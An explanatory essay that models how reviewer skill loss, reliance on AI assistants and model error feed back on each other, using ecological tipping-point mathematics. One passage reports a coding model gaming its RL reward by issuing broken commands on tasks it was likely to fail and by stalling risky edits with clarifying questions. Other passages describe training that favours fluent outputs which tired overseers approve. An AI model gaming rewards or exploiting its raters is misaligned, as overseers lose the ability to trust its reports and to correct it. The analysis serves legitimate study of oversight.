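# Tipping thresholds in coupled models of reviewer skill and model error

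## Human review, training signals and the mathematics of tipping

AI companies train their models partly on people's reactions to earlier outputs, including approvals, rejections, edits and complaints. People who review AI output therefore both stop errors before they do harm and supply a signal that shapes the next model. Both jobs require telling right answers from wrong ones. Reviewers keep that ability through practice, and a good AI system takes much of the practice away. Depending on how strongly reviewer skill and model error affect each other, the combined system of reviewers and models might hold steady, drift without anyone noticing, or tip into a state that is hard to leave. The mathematics for distinguishing these outcomes comes largely from ecology, where researchers have long tried to explain why some lakes and forests change abruptly and do not change back.

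### The loop in one review team

Some programming tools already train on their users' reactions. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its suggestion model, Tab, on which suggestions people accept and reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains its larger coding model, Composer, in a similar way, using reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the result. Each cycle takes about five hours.

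Suppose a team of programmers works in such an arrangement. An AI assistant drafts changes to their software, they approve or reject each draft, and their verdicts train the next version. At first they read every change closely and reject a fair number. As the assistant improves, rejections become rare, and reading each change line by line starts to seem like a poor use of time. So they reasonably begin to accept more changes without working out for themselves whether the code does what it should.

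Relying on the model also means that reviewers diagnose fewer faults themselves. After a year or so, they miss some faults they would once have spotted. A faulty change that nobody catches is recorded as approved, and training strengthens whatever produced it. The next model may then make more of the errors the team has stopped seeing, while its visible record improves. As a result, the team relies on it more and diagnoses even fewer faults itself.

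Four quantities describe it. Reviewer skill, *s*, is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reviewer without AI help catches an error in an output. Reliance, *r*, is the share of work in which the reviewer accepts the AI's answer without working the case through. Model error, *e*, is the true share of the model's outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Caught errors, *o*, are the share of outputs that reviewers see to be wrong. If nothing else brings errors to light, *o* = *s* × *e*. A team with skill 0.8, reviewing a model that errs in 10 outputs out of 100, catches 8. Let skill slip to 0.5 while the model stays exactly as it was, and the team catches 5. To anyone who counts rejections, the model has improved. (The formula is a simplification. It lets unaided skill stand in for detection in everyday review, and a skilled reviewer who is skimming will do worse.)

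Jackson and colleagues would object to part of this account. They argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial benchmark because they want their software to work, and that each attempt by the model to game the reward amounts to a bug report. Their own examples only partly support this argument. At one stage, the training pipeline discarded every case in which Composer issued an invalid command, and Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. At another, it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not count against it. The company's own monitoring revealed this second problem. A bug report depends on someone noticing the bug, and the loop concerns that person's ability to do so.

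### From Bainbridge's operators to retrained models

The worry about lost practice goes back to Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people quickly retrieve only the knowledge they use often. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one, who must take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may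 need the greatest spending on operator training.

Her control systems did not learn from their operators, though, so a rusty operator's mistakes in an emergency left the controller unchanged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes how reviewers can also affect the machine. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little direction. An alert overseer may question an agent's plan and withhold approval, while a tired one approves quickly and accepts a rationale because it reads fluently. If developers then count approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, wherever approval is an unreliable sign of correctness.

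Mitchell and colleagues cite studies for several of the links but present the full loop as a possibility, without measuring it. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing faster than research on human attention can follow. This is a reason to expect slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. They also note that developers increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from other AI systems, and they count this as another weakness in human correction. But where reviewers' verdicts carry little weight in training, a tired reviewer also does less damage to the next model.

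Tiredness and lost skill are different conditions, and the mathematics depends on separating them. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish three problems: an expert is out of touch with the current situation, a checker defers to the machine's advice, or a checker's own ability has faded. Bainbridge had already drawn some of these distinctions. She described operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking manual control to get a feel for the current state of the process, which even a superb operator lacks on arrival. She also cited experiments in which motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened.

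A rest or a briefing repairs these lapses. Deference, which researchers call automation bias, occurs when a reviewer who could find the error alone accepts the machine's answer instead. It appears in the loop as higher reliance. Lost skill returns only through practice, if at all, so it lasts longer than the effects of a bad afternoon. To test for lost skill, a rested reviewer can work through a case without the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in everyday work as a check on overseers. A missed error shows that review has failed but cannot by itself show which of these failures occurred. Fatigue can still have a lasting effect if the hasty approvals have already trained a model.

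### Rates of change, steady states and basins

A lake is a good place to learn the mathematics, because a single quantity tells the story. Shallow lakes can be clear and full of plants, or cloudy with algae. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, offer a minimal model that fits them. Let *x* be the amount of nutrient suspended in the water as algae. Nutrients wash in from the surrounding land at a rate *L*, the load. The lake loses them in proportion to how much there is. And it recycles some from within, very little while the water is clear and much more once it clouds. With illustrative numbers the model becomes

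dx/dt = L − x + 1.8x² / (1 + x²)

The left side is the rate of change of *x*: positive when the lake is getting cloudier, negative when it is clearing.

At a load of 0.12, the rate of change plotted against *x* starts just above zero, becomes negative at *x* = 0.17, turns positive at 0.62, and becomes negative again at 1.13. These three values of *x* are steady states, where nothing changes.

The slope of the curve at a steady state determines what happens after a small disturbance. At 0.17 the curve slopes downwards, so if a lake becomes slightly cloudier, the rate of change turns negative and the lake clears again. That steady state is stable, and so is the one at 1.13. At 0.62 the curve slopes upwards, so a small disturbance in either direction grows. A lake could in principle stay at 0.62, but only if nothing disturbed it.

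Every starting value below 0.62 leads to the clear lake, and every value above it leads to the cloudy one. These two ranges are the basins of attraction. The lake is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same load, and which one it is in depends on its history. Ecologists often picture the lake's state as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where the ridge between them is the unstable state.

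In a model with two variables, such as skill and reliance, the tipping threshold is a line that separates the starting points into basins, each leading to a different long-run outcome. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) and *The enrichment paradox* (2026) both find such basins in models of human skill and delegation to AI.

### Two ways for a steady state to fail

Raising the load lifts the whole curve. The clear state and the ridge move towards each other until, at a load of about 0.154, they meet at *x* = 0.35 and vanish in what mathematicians call a fold. A lake at 0.35 then has no steady state nearby, and *x* rises to about 1.25. Returning the load to 0.12 does not clear the lake, because the cloudy state still exists at that load and the lake is in its basin. The lake clears only when the load falls below about 0.094, where the cloudy state disappears in a second fold.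 The gap between these two thresholds is called hysteresis.

Near a fold, a system's state can change little while it becomes much easier to tip. As the load rises from 0.12 to 0.15, the clear lake moves only from 0.17 to 0.29, but the push needed to tip it shrinks from 0.45 to 0.13, and the lake takes about three and a half times as long to recover from a small disturbance. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, review attempts to use this slowing as an alarm and warn that it can occur without a tipping point and can be absent before one.

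A lake can also tip while its load stays constant. At a load of 0.12, one storm that stirs *x* past 0.62 is enough. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) distinguishes tipping caused by a changing parameter (bifurcation-induced) from tipping caused by a shock (noise-induced). *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) traces the phrase "tipping point" to Morton Grodzins, who used it in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white families left a neighbourhood, and shows that later writers have applied it to thresholds, events and moments. For reviewers, the relevant tipping threshold is either a parameter value (the load of 0.154) or a boundary between starting points (the ridge at 0.62) past which the system moves to a different steady state.

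A steady state can also lose stability without any jump, as Le Penru and colleagues show with a harvested population. In the simplest version of the model, a fish stock *x* grows at the rate x(1 − x) while boats remove Bx, where *B* is the fishing effort. The steady states are an empty sea, *x* = 0, and *x* = 1 − *B*. While *B* is below 1, the stock settles at 1 − *B*, and the empty sea is unstable because a few fish would multiply. The two states meet at *B* = 1, and above that the empty sea is stable. This is a transcritical change, in which both states persist but swap stability. The stock declines gradually, to 0.1 at an effort of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, and it rebuilds if effort drops back below 1 while some fish remain. If the catch levels off as fish become plentiful, instead of growing in proportion to the stock, the same population can go through a fold.

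A team that has let its assistant do too much can recover from a transcritical change by slightly reducing the assistant's role, as long as some skill is left. After a fold, it has to reduce that role by much more than the increase that caused the tipping. Transcritical changes tend to be smooth, but *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023) describes a model of savanna and forest that tips abruptly through two of them.

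### When a steep decline is a threshold

Two stable states require a positive feedback, a chain of effects that reinforces the change it started from. Paige and colleagues' rule for finding one is to multiply the signs of the effects around the loop. In the review team, more skill means more caught errors (plus), more caught errors mean less reliance (minus), and more reliance means less skill (minus). The product is positive, so a loss of skill leads to further loss. The team also has a stabilising loop, in which more model error means more caught errors, less reliance, more practice, better correction and therefore less model error. Which loop dominates depends on their relative strengths, which the signs alone do not show.

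Scheffer and colleagues state that their lake can have two stable states only if recycling, at its steepest, rises faster with *x* than removal does. With the formula above, this requires a recycling coefficient above about 1.54. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) similarly reports that skill erosion produces two stable outcomes only if it outweighs an opposing effect of crowding.

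With the lake's coefficient at 1.5, just short of the condition, raising the load from 0.193 to 0.210 takes *x* from 0.40 to 0.75, so a 9 per cent increase in load nearly doubles the cloudiness. Plotted over time, this would look like a collapse. But the lake has only one steady state at each load, so lowering the load to 0.193 brings it back to 0.40 by the same path.

So a sudden drop in the data proves little. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, list the hints that field records can offer, such as jumps over time, sites that cluster into two groups, or two separate response curves, and conclude that none is decisive. The driving condition may itself have jumped, or the response may merely be steep. Experiments do better:

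- Start from different states under the same conditions and see whether the outcomes converge. Gravel pits in one part of England stayed clear or cloudy for decades depending on how the diggers had excavated them.
- Disturb the system once and see whether it returns. A temporary cut in the fish stock turned one of the cloudy pits clear for the long term.
- Move the driving condition up and then down, and see whether the system retraces its path. In the Dutch Lake Veluwe, plant cover followed different paths as phosphorus rose and fell.

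All of these can mislead if the observation period is too short. Lake Zwemlust, also in the Netherlands, stayed clear for six years after a similar treatment and then began to revert. Any system that responds slowly will also trace something like a hysteresis loop when conditions change faster than it can follow. This applies to reviewers, whose skill may take months to fade or return. If a company expands AI assistance in spring and withdraws it in summer, unaided detection may well be lower in August than it was in March at the same level of assistance, even if only one stable state exists. The comparison becomes informative once each level of assistance has lasted long enough for skill to stop changing.

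Scheffer and Carpenter would put the burden of proof on those who deny that alternative states exist, partly because theory makes such states likely in ecosystems and partly because wrongly assuming that damage is reversible does more harm than the opposite mistake. Only the second reason applies easily to review teams, since nobody has comparable theory and observations on them and the strength of the feedback is still an open question.

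## When skill loss and reliance alone produce two stable outcomes

Suppose for now that the team's assistant never changes, so its error rate stays the same however badly people review its work. Only skill and reliance can then change. People who rely on the assistant lose skill, and people with less skill have more reason to rely on it. Several models from 2026 cover this half of the loop. They describe people who do a task such as writing or programming with AI help, so "skill" means how well a person does the task alone. For a review team, that is only a proxy for the probability of catching an error. A programmer who writes good code will usually spot a fault in someone else's, but a person can be good at one and not the other.

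### Reliance that follows performance

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* describes a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks, hands a share *r* of them to the AI and does the rest alone. An outside evaluator, such as a teacher, scores every result. Skill grows with the tasks the person does alone and fades with those handed over. Reliance grows when the AI's results are better than the person's own, and shrinks when they are worse. With *a* for the AI's skill, on the same scale from 0 to 1, the equations are

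ds/dt = s(1 − s) [α(1 − r)(1 − s) − βrs]

dr/dt = κr(1 − r) [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The practice rate is α and the decay rate is β. The paper sets α to 1 by its choice of time unit, so β is the strength of decay relative to practice. The constant κ sets how quickly reliance adjusts. The person's loss, a penalty that is zero for perfect work, is (1 − s)², and the AI's is (1 − a)². The factors s(1 − s) and r(1 − r) keep s and r between 0 and 1 and slow their change near those limits. These factors are a mathematical convenience, and the paper doesn't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

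If a manager fixes the share of tasks that go to the AI, only the first equation matters. Skill stops changing where practice and decay cancel, at

s = (1 − r) / (1 − r + βr)

With β = 2, the paper's default, skill settles at 0.67 when reliance is 0.2, at 0.33 when it is 0.5 and at 0.11 when it is 0.8. Practice outweighs decay below the steady value and the reverse is true above it, so skill settles at that value from any starting point between 0 and 1. Heavy reliance greatly reduces skill, but there is no threshold. If the manager cuts reliance from 0.8 back to 0.2, skill climbs from 0.11 back to 0.67.

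Now let reliance follow performance. It rises whenever the person's skill is below the AI's and falls whenever it is above, so it can rest at an intermediate value only if the two are equal. Skill then holds steady only at one level of reliance:

r = (1 − a) / (1 − a + βa)

For an AI skill of 0.5 and β = 2, this gives a steady state at skill 0.5 and reliance 1/3. If someone at that point starts to hand over 35 per cent of tasks instead of 33, their skill drifts down towards 0.48, below the AI's. The AI's results now look better, so they hand over more and their skill falls further, until they reach full reliance and no skill. Someone who hands over 31 per cent drifts the other way, towards full skill and no reliance.

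The middle steady state is a saddle, meaning that the system approaches it from some directions and moves away from it in others. The starting points that lead exactly into the saddle form a curve, which is the tipping threshold. The paper proves that this curve runs upwards from no skill and no reliance to full skill and full reliance, and that the system cannot cycle. With the default κ of 3, the curve passes through a reliance of about 0.24 at skill 0.4, and about 0.43 at skill 0.6. So of two people who start with a skill of 0.4, one who starts by handing over a fifth of the work ends up fully skilled, and one who starts by handing over three tenths ends up with no skill. The second person's skill rises to about 0.43 before it starts to fall. Beginners tip at the lowest reliance, but enough reliance will tip anyone whose skill is less than perfect.

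The person who tips also has little reason to object at the time. Their loss starts at 0.33 with the AI, compared with 0.36 without it, and falls to 0.25, the AI's own loss. But they miss the improvement that practice would have brought. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and never uses the AI overtakes it after about 0.7 time units and approaches a loss of zero. This comparison favors practice because, in these equations, anyone who works alone long enough becomes perfect. A real person whose skill levels off below the AI's would never overtake it.

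A better AI lowers the boundary between the two outcomes. The saddle moves to a reliance of 0.18 when AI skill is 0.7, and to 0.05 when it is 0.9. From any starting point, a better AI makes reliance grow faster or shrink more slowly, so at every later moment the person relies on it more and has less skill. Some people who were heading for the high-skill outcome therefore end up at the low-skill one, and no one switches the other way. The gains from using the AI also last longer, so the person gets less warning. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and works alone needs about 11 time units to reach the skill of a 0.9 AI, fifteen times as long as for a 0.5 AI.

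The skilled outcome remains stable as long as AI skill, a, is below 1. A near-perfect worker who hands over a few tasks still outperforms the AI, so reliance shrinks again. Near full skill, it shrinks at a rate of κ(1 − a)², which is 1/25 as fast at a = 0.9 as at a = 0.5. A better AI therefore causes harm by moving the boundary between the two outcomes closer to the skilled one, until a temporary push, such as a few months of tight deadlines, can carry a worker over it.

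### Crowding and persistent habits

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* describes a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. People occasionally compare themselves with someone chosen at random, and they tend to copy whoever earns more. Working alone earns an amount equal to the person's skill, so perfect skill earns 1. Using AI earns *b* − *cr*, where *b* is the benefit of AI when hardly anyone else uses it, *r* is the share of people who use it (reliance, counted in people instead of tasks) and *c* is the strength of crowding. Crowding lowers earnings because AI output tends to look alike, and where originality is valued, it is worth less the more of it there is.

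If unused skill fades to zero, average skill settles at 1 − *r*. The advantage of using AI is then

b − cr − (1 − r) = b − 1 + (1 − c)r

When *c* is below 1, this advantage grows with the number of users, because lost skill makes working alone less attractive faster than crowding devalues the AI's output. Adoption then feeds itself, and for any *b* between *c* and 1 the population can stay at either extreme. When *c* is above 1, each new user makes AI less attractive to the next one, and for any *b* between 1 and *c* the population settles on a mixture. So skill loss produces two stable outcomes only if its reinforcing effect outweighs crowding. The full condition adds two complications. Skill may fade only as far as a floor *f*, and people also switch at random at a small rate *m*. Two outcomes are then possible, for some range of *b*, exactly when

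1 − f − c > 8m

In the paper's main example, *c* is 0.25, the floor is zero and *m* is 0.002, so the left side is 0.75 and the right side 0.016. As the benefit of AI rises, the population stays skilled until *b* reaches 0.925, when the AI is worth almost as much as a perfectly skilled person. Only about 5 per cent of people use AI at that point. The skilled state then vanishes in a fold, adoption rises above 99 per cent and average skill falls to almost zero. If the benefit falls again, people keep using AI until *b* reaches 0.325, about a third of the value of a perfectly skilled person. Without random switching, the upper threshold would be 1, as in the delegation model, so even a little random switching lowers it noticeably.

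The condition assumes that crowding grows in proportion to adoption. If crowding grows differently, tipping can occur even when crowding outweighs skill loss, either between no adoption and partial adoption or between partial and nearly complete adoption.

It also assumes that the people who work alone have only average skill. That is reasonable if everyone switches back and forth from day to day. If people keep the same habit for months, those who work alone practise all the time and stay good at it, so the alternative to AI does not get worse as quickly as the average suggests. Let *p* be the speed at which skill adapts divided by the speed at which people change their habits. The reinforcing effect shrinks by a factor of 1 + *p*, and the condition becomes

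(1 − f)/(1 + p) − c > 8m

When *p* is 1, the thresholds are about 0.79 and 0.96, a gap of 0.17, down from 0.60. The gap closes when *p* exceeds about 2.8. Simulations of 4,000 individuals gave similar results.

Persistent habits also have a drawback, because they split the population. At a *p* of about 3, an average skill of 0.6 comes from one group near 1 and another near 0. Such a review team would catch the same share of errors as a uniform team with the same average skill if it assigned cases at random, since *o* = *s* × *e* is linear in *s*. It could do better by sending difficult cases to the reviewers who still practise, but it would have a serious problem when they left.

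Nobody pays reviewers for original verdicts, so crowding (*c*) is probably small for them, which makes two stable outcomes easier to get. The paper's extension to varied output also links weaker crowding to two outcomes. When AI output becomes more diverse, crowding weakens. People then take up AI at almost the same benefit as before, but they keep using it until the benefit falls much lower.

### Steep temptation and costly skill

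Reliance need not follow results at all. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, lets people turn to a tool when it is available and their own skill has dropped too low for comfort. Its quality does not enter directly. What varies is availability, *v*, from 0 to 1. With the model's baseline numbers, the equations are

ds/dt = (1 − r)(T − s) − 1.2rs

dr/dt = 3vσ(1 − r) − (1.1 − v)r, where σ = 1 / (1 + e^(12(s − 0.5)))

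*T* is the upper limit on the skill that practice can build, and it is 1 in the baseline. The temptation to use the tool, σ, is close to zero at full skill, 0.23 at skill 0.6 and 0.77 at skill 0.4.

The model has two stable states for availabilities between 0.38 and 0.87. At 0.6, for example, skill can settle at 0.99 or 0.19, with a saddle at 0.67. Skill is still about 0.91 when availability reaches 0.87, so there is little warning before it falls to about 0.07. It recovers only when availability drops below 0.38. Someone who starts using the tool with no skill becomes dependent on it once availability passes about 0.38, while a well-trained person stays skilled until about 0.87. Between these thresholds, two people with the same access can end up in opposite states because one of them learned first. Krakauer concludes that people should learn arithmetic before they get a calculator, and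 programming before they get a coding agent.

The equations can have more than one steady state only if temptation rises sharply enough. The steepness, which is the number inside the exponential, must be above about 6, whatever the availability, and the baseline uses 12. With a gentler response, skill declines smoothly as the tool becomes more available and recovers along the same path, like the lake whose recycling was just too weak. Nobody has measured the steepness for reviewers, and Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as indirect.

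Krakauer then adds a cost of acquiring and keeping the skill, which slows learning and erodes existing skill even when the tool is unavailable. As the cost rises, the two folds move to lower availabilities and approach each other, meeting at a cost of about 0.86 (in the model's units). Above that cost there is no hysteresis, but review still suffers, because skill is poor at every availability and no amount of earlier training makes a lasting difference. At the critical cost, even a person who never uses the tool can sustain a skill of only about 0.73, and any availability lowers it further. For a team that checks something very hard to learn, the absence of a tipping point may mean only that the team could never have sustained high skill.

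The ceiling *T* has a similar effect. Krakauer interprets it as the transparency of the tool, meaning the fraction of its workings that a user can reproduce mentally. *T* is high for a map and low for satellite navigation. If *T* is below 0.5, skill always stays in the range where temptation is strong, and everyone becomes dependent however skilled they were. The model covers only people who always work with the tool and learn through it, so its alarming implication for opaque AI systems may not extend to code reviewers. They can also learn from colleagues, failing tests and the code itself, without understanding how the AI works. For reviewers, the ceiling probably depends more on the task than on the tool.

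### The threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* reports that human capability collapses once AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85, where 1 means parity with human experts. It also calculates that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023, averaged over four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law. If this threshold were a property of the equations, skilled work in many fields would have lost its stable state years ago.

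The equations are close relatives of those above:

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − r) − βrs

dr/dt = r(1 − r) [γ(a − s) + δr]

Here ε, set to 0.01, lets a person with no skill begin to learn. The constant γ sets how strongly reliance responds to the gap between AI and human skill, and δ is social pressure, which makes reliance grow faster the more common it already is. The state with full skill and no reliance is an equilibrium. A small amount of reliance added there grows at the rate γ(a − 1), which is negative for every *a* below 1, so the reliance dies out and the equilibrium is stable. No qualitative change occurs at *a* = 0.85. The skilled state loses stability only when *a* reaches 1, where it meets the saddle in a transcritical bifurcation.

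The figure comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random noise in both skill and reliance. The researchers ran it 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI capability, from 0.50 to 0.99, and averaged skill over the last 20 steps. They defined the critical threshold as the capability level at which this average falls most steeply. The average is 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95.

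According to the paper, the simulation tips earlier than the equations because noise pushes people across the boundary between the basins. Noise can do this, but the simulated people all start with a skill near 0.8 and a reliance near 0.1, and that starting point probably accounts for much of the result. An AI with a capability above 0.8 is better than they are, so reliance grows from the first step, whereas the gap in skill holds reliance back when the AI is worse. In the supplement's noise-free runs of the equations, which start at skill 0.95 and reliance 0.02, skill stays near 1 for every AI capability below 1. If the simulated people had started at a skill of 0.6, the simulation would presumably have tipped earlier. The paper's sensitivity tests put the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92, but they vary the rates and the breadth of the AI's abilities rather than the starting point,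 so they don't show how much the starting point matters.

The number therefore marks where a basin boundary crosses the starting skill of one group of people watched for a limited time. It doesn't show that an assistant scoring 0.9 will take away a team of experts' skill, or that one scoring 0.7 is safe for a team of beginners. The paper says in its discussion that current evidence supports its decay rates but not the threshold, which it calls a hypothesis derived from the model.

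### What happens when the premises change

All four models assume that work handed to the AI gives no practice. Reviewing surely gives some, and how much this matters depends on what a reviewer can learn from it. The delegation paper tests a version in which people learn by studying the AI's answers, so that their skill moves towards the AI's. This raises the skill level of the low-skill state, for example from 0 to 0.25 when this learning is as strong as decay and AI skill is 0.5. The state can't disappear, though, because studying the AI can't lift people above the AI's level, and reliance falls only once they are above it.

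The low-skill outcome can disappear if reviewing AI answers also builds skill. Suppose that each accepted answer gives a fraction *q* of the practice of an unaided case, and that only the rest counts as disuse. In the delegation model, the low-skill outcome then disappears once *q* exceeds 1 minus the reliance at the saddle. This threshold is two thirds with the default numbers and 95 per cent with an AI skill of 0.9. Skimming and approving answers will give far less practice than that. Krakauer's definitions avoid the problem by counting output that a user reconstructs and verifies as the user's own work. The definition of reliance for the review team does the same, so a team that works through its cases has low reliance however much of the drafting the AI does.

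Smaller amounts of practice raise skill in the low-skill outcome but do not eliminate that outcome. In the simulation behind the 0.85 figure, at an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53.

Reviewers also have more than one skill. The delegation paper reports that when two skills contribute to one result and people set one level of reliance for both, there are still two outcomes, but the boundary between them becomes a surface. If people decide separately for each skill, and the skills do not affect each other, each skill has its own pair of outcomes and the team has up to four combined outcomes. A team might stay good at spotting security holes but lose the ability to spot performance problems. *The enrichment paradox* considers people who invest the time saved on one skill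 in another. Their total capability rises modestly, but only while the AI is good at the first skill and poor at the second, and both skills collapse when the AI is good at both.

Skills may also support each other, which creates a feedback that does not involve reliance. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, follow two broad mental abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, each of which helps the other grow. Their model has no variable for how much people use AI. A powerful AI directly changes the strength of the links between the abilities or the rate at which each fades, and the effect switches on gradually as the AI's capability approaches the human level. When they changed one link or fading rate at a time, by at most half its normal size, both abilities rose or fell together. But if AI weakens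 the contribution of reasoning to knowledge far enough, the stable state in which people have both abilities can disappear in a fold. If accumulated knowledge starts to hinder reasoning, the two abilities can instead rise and fall in endless cycles, which cannot happen in the delegation model.

So adding dimensions to a model can create more ways to tip as well as more ways to avoid tipping. It is unclear whether this applies to reviewers. Jolakoski and colleagues model general ability on an IQ scale over decades, and they chose the strength of the AI's influence to explore possibilities. They describe irreversible decline caused by AI as an open question.

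People who have lost a skill often recover it faster than they first learned it, which would weaken claims of irreversibility. In the delegation model, if practice is ten times stronger relative to decay (β = 0.2), the saddle moves from a reliance of 0.33 to 0.83. Far fewer people then end up without skill, but the low-skill state is still stable, because someone who hands over everything gets no practice and so can't relearn. A floor on skill is more effective because it can remove the low-skill state. If skill never fades below 0.3, the saddle moves to 0.56, and if the floor is above the AI's own skill, the low outcome disappears, since even a completely rusty person sees that the AI does worse. In the adoption model with *c* = 0.25, the low outcome disappears if the floor is above about 0.73, or above 0.47 if habits are persistent enough for *p* to be 1.

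*The enrichment paradox* makes the strongest claim of irreversibility, but its own equation doesn't support it. The supplement estimates that a person with no skill, cut off from AI completely, would need about 2,000 time units to reach a skill of 0.5. Solving the equation with the same parameters gives about 92. The larger figure seems to treat the very slow initial rate of learning as permanent, but learning in this model speeds up as skill returns. The paper's separate sensitivity analysis gives 78 for a similar recovery. At a decay rate of 0.05, within the range the paper simulates, skill takes about 88 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01. So in this model the low-skill state persists for people who keep using the AI, but those who give it up regain their skill in about the time they took to lose it.

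Finally, people may not base their reliance on performance. If a rule fixes their reliance, there is one steady state, as in the manager's case above. Random misjudgement matters less, because the two outcomes and the sharp boundary between them remain when the delegation paper adds noise to people's comparisons, including in a version where less skilled people judge more erratically. Social pressure and consistent overestimation of the AI both enlarge the low-skill basin, because reliance can grow even among people who are better than the AI. If the AI's true skill is 0.5 but people believe it is 0.7, the saddle is where it would be for an AI with a true skill of 0.7, and people with a skill of 0.6 rely more and more on an AI that is worse than they are.

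That last case is the most worrying one for review because the delegation model has an outside evaluator who scores every task, and a review team usually doesn't. Its members judge the AI's work themselves, and as they lose skill they miss more of its errors. They would then rate the AI more highly even though it hadn't changed, and the boundary would move towards them.

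## How review quality determines model error

Suppose the reviewers' skill stays fixed while the model changes with every round of training, and their verdicts are its only source of correction. The model's error rate then depends on how fast new errors appear relative to how fast errors are corrected.

### New errors against corrections

An illustrative equation for that race is

de/dt = u(1 − e) − kse

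The first term is the error inflow. Each month, a fraction *u* of the work the model gets right starts to go wrong. Users may bring new kinds of task, a software library may change, training for one ability may damage another, or the developer may have trained the model on its own output. The factor 1 − *e* appears because only correct outputs can become wrong. The second term is correction. Reviewers catch a share *s* of the wrong outputs, and training removes, at the correction rate *k*, the faults they catch.

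Model error stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

e = u / (u + ks) = 1 / (1 + gs)

where *g*, the correction ratio, is *k* divided by *u*. With *g* = 9, even perfect reviewers leave the model with an error rate of 10 per cent, because new errors keep arriving while training removes the old ones. Reviewers with a skill of 0.8 leave it at 12 per cent, those with 0.5 at 18 per cent, and those with 0.2 at 36 per cent. If nobody catches anything, every output eventually goes wrong. That last result is an artefact of the equation, since a real product would lose its users long before.

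Losing skill adds little to the model's error at first. A fall in skill from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 1.5 percentage points, while a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 adds almost 9. The model also approaches its steady error more slowly when reviewers are less skilled. With *u* = 0.06 and *k* = 0.54 a month, it closes nearly two thirds of the gap to that error in two months if reviewers have skill 0.8, and in six months if they have skill 0.2. Each level of skill has only one steady error rate, so if the reviewers regain their skill, the model returns to its old error rate.

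### When missed errors become training examples

So far, an error that reviewers miss merely survives. It can also spread, because developers may treat an approved output as an example of good work. An extra term represents this:

de/dt = u(1 − e) − kse + m(1 − s)e(1 − e)

Here (1 − s)e is the share of outputs that are wrong and pass review, *m* is the strength with which training reinforces them, and the last factor slows the growth as fewer correct outputs remain.

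Suppose that the inflow is negligible and errors are still rare. The equation reduces to de/dt = [m(1 − s) − ks]e, so errors multiply whenever m(1 − s) is larger than ks, which means whenever

s < m / (m + k)

This critical skill is 0.25 when *k* = 0.54 and *m* = 0.18 a month. Rare errors double about every 19 months at a skill of 0.2 and about every 6 months at 0.1, but halve every 19 months at 0.3.

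Without inflow, this is the equation for a harvested fish stock, with errors in place of fish and reviewers in place of boats, so the change at a skill of 0.25 is transcritical. Just below this critical skill, the error rate settles at a low value. It rises steadily as skill falls further, to 25 per cent at a skill of 0.2 and 67 per cent at 0.1. Inflow smooths out the change. With *u* back at 0.06, the steady error is 13 per cent at a skill of 0.8, 23 per cent at 0.5 and 48 per cent at 0.25, with no visible break at the critical value. Each level of skill still has only one steady state. A model that tips between two stable error rates needs another mechanism, such as reviewer skill that responds to the model.

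The reinforcement term needs justifying, because approved right answers also become positive examples. If approved right and wrong answers earned the same credit, approval would give wrong answers no relative advantage, and catching some of them would make errors shrink at any reviewer skill above zero. So *m* has to be the extra credit that a passed error earns over an approved right answer. This surplus is plausible where the flaw itself makes the output easier to approve. For example, code that skips an awkward case is shorter and reads more cleanly. Mitchell and colleagues describe the human rater as a part of the reward system that a model can exploit. But the surplus is an assumption, and nobody has measured *m* for a review team.

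A published analysis of noisy graders shows what happens without the surplus. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common training method that samples several answers to the same question, grades each as right or wrong, and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Their grader makes mistakes at fixed rates, whatever the wrong answer looks like. In the simplest case their equation, with the symbols used here, is

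de/dt = −ηJe²(1 − e)² / σ

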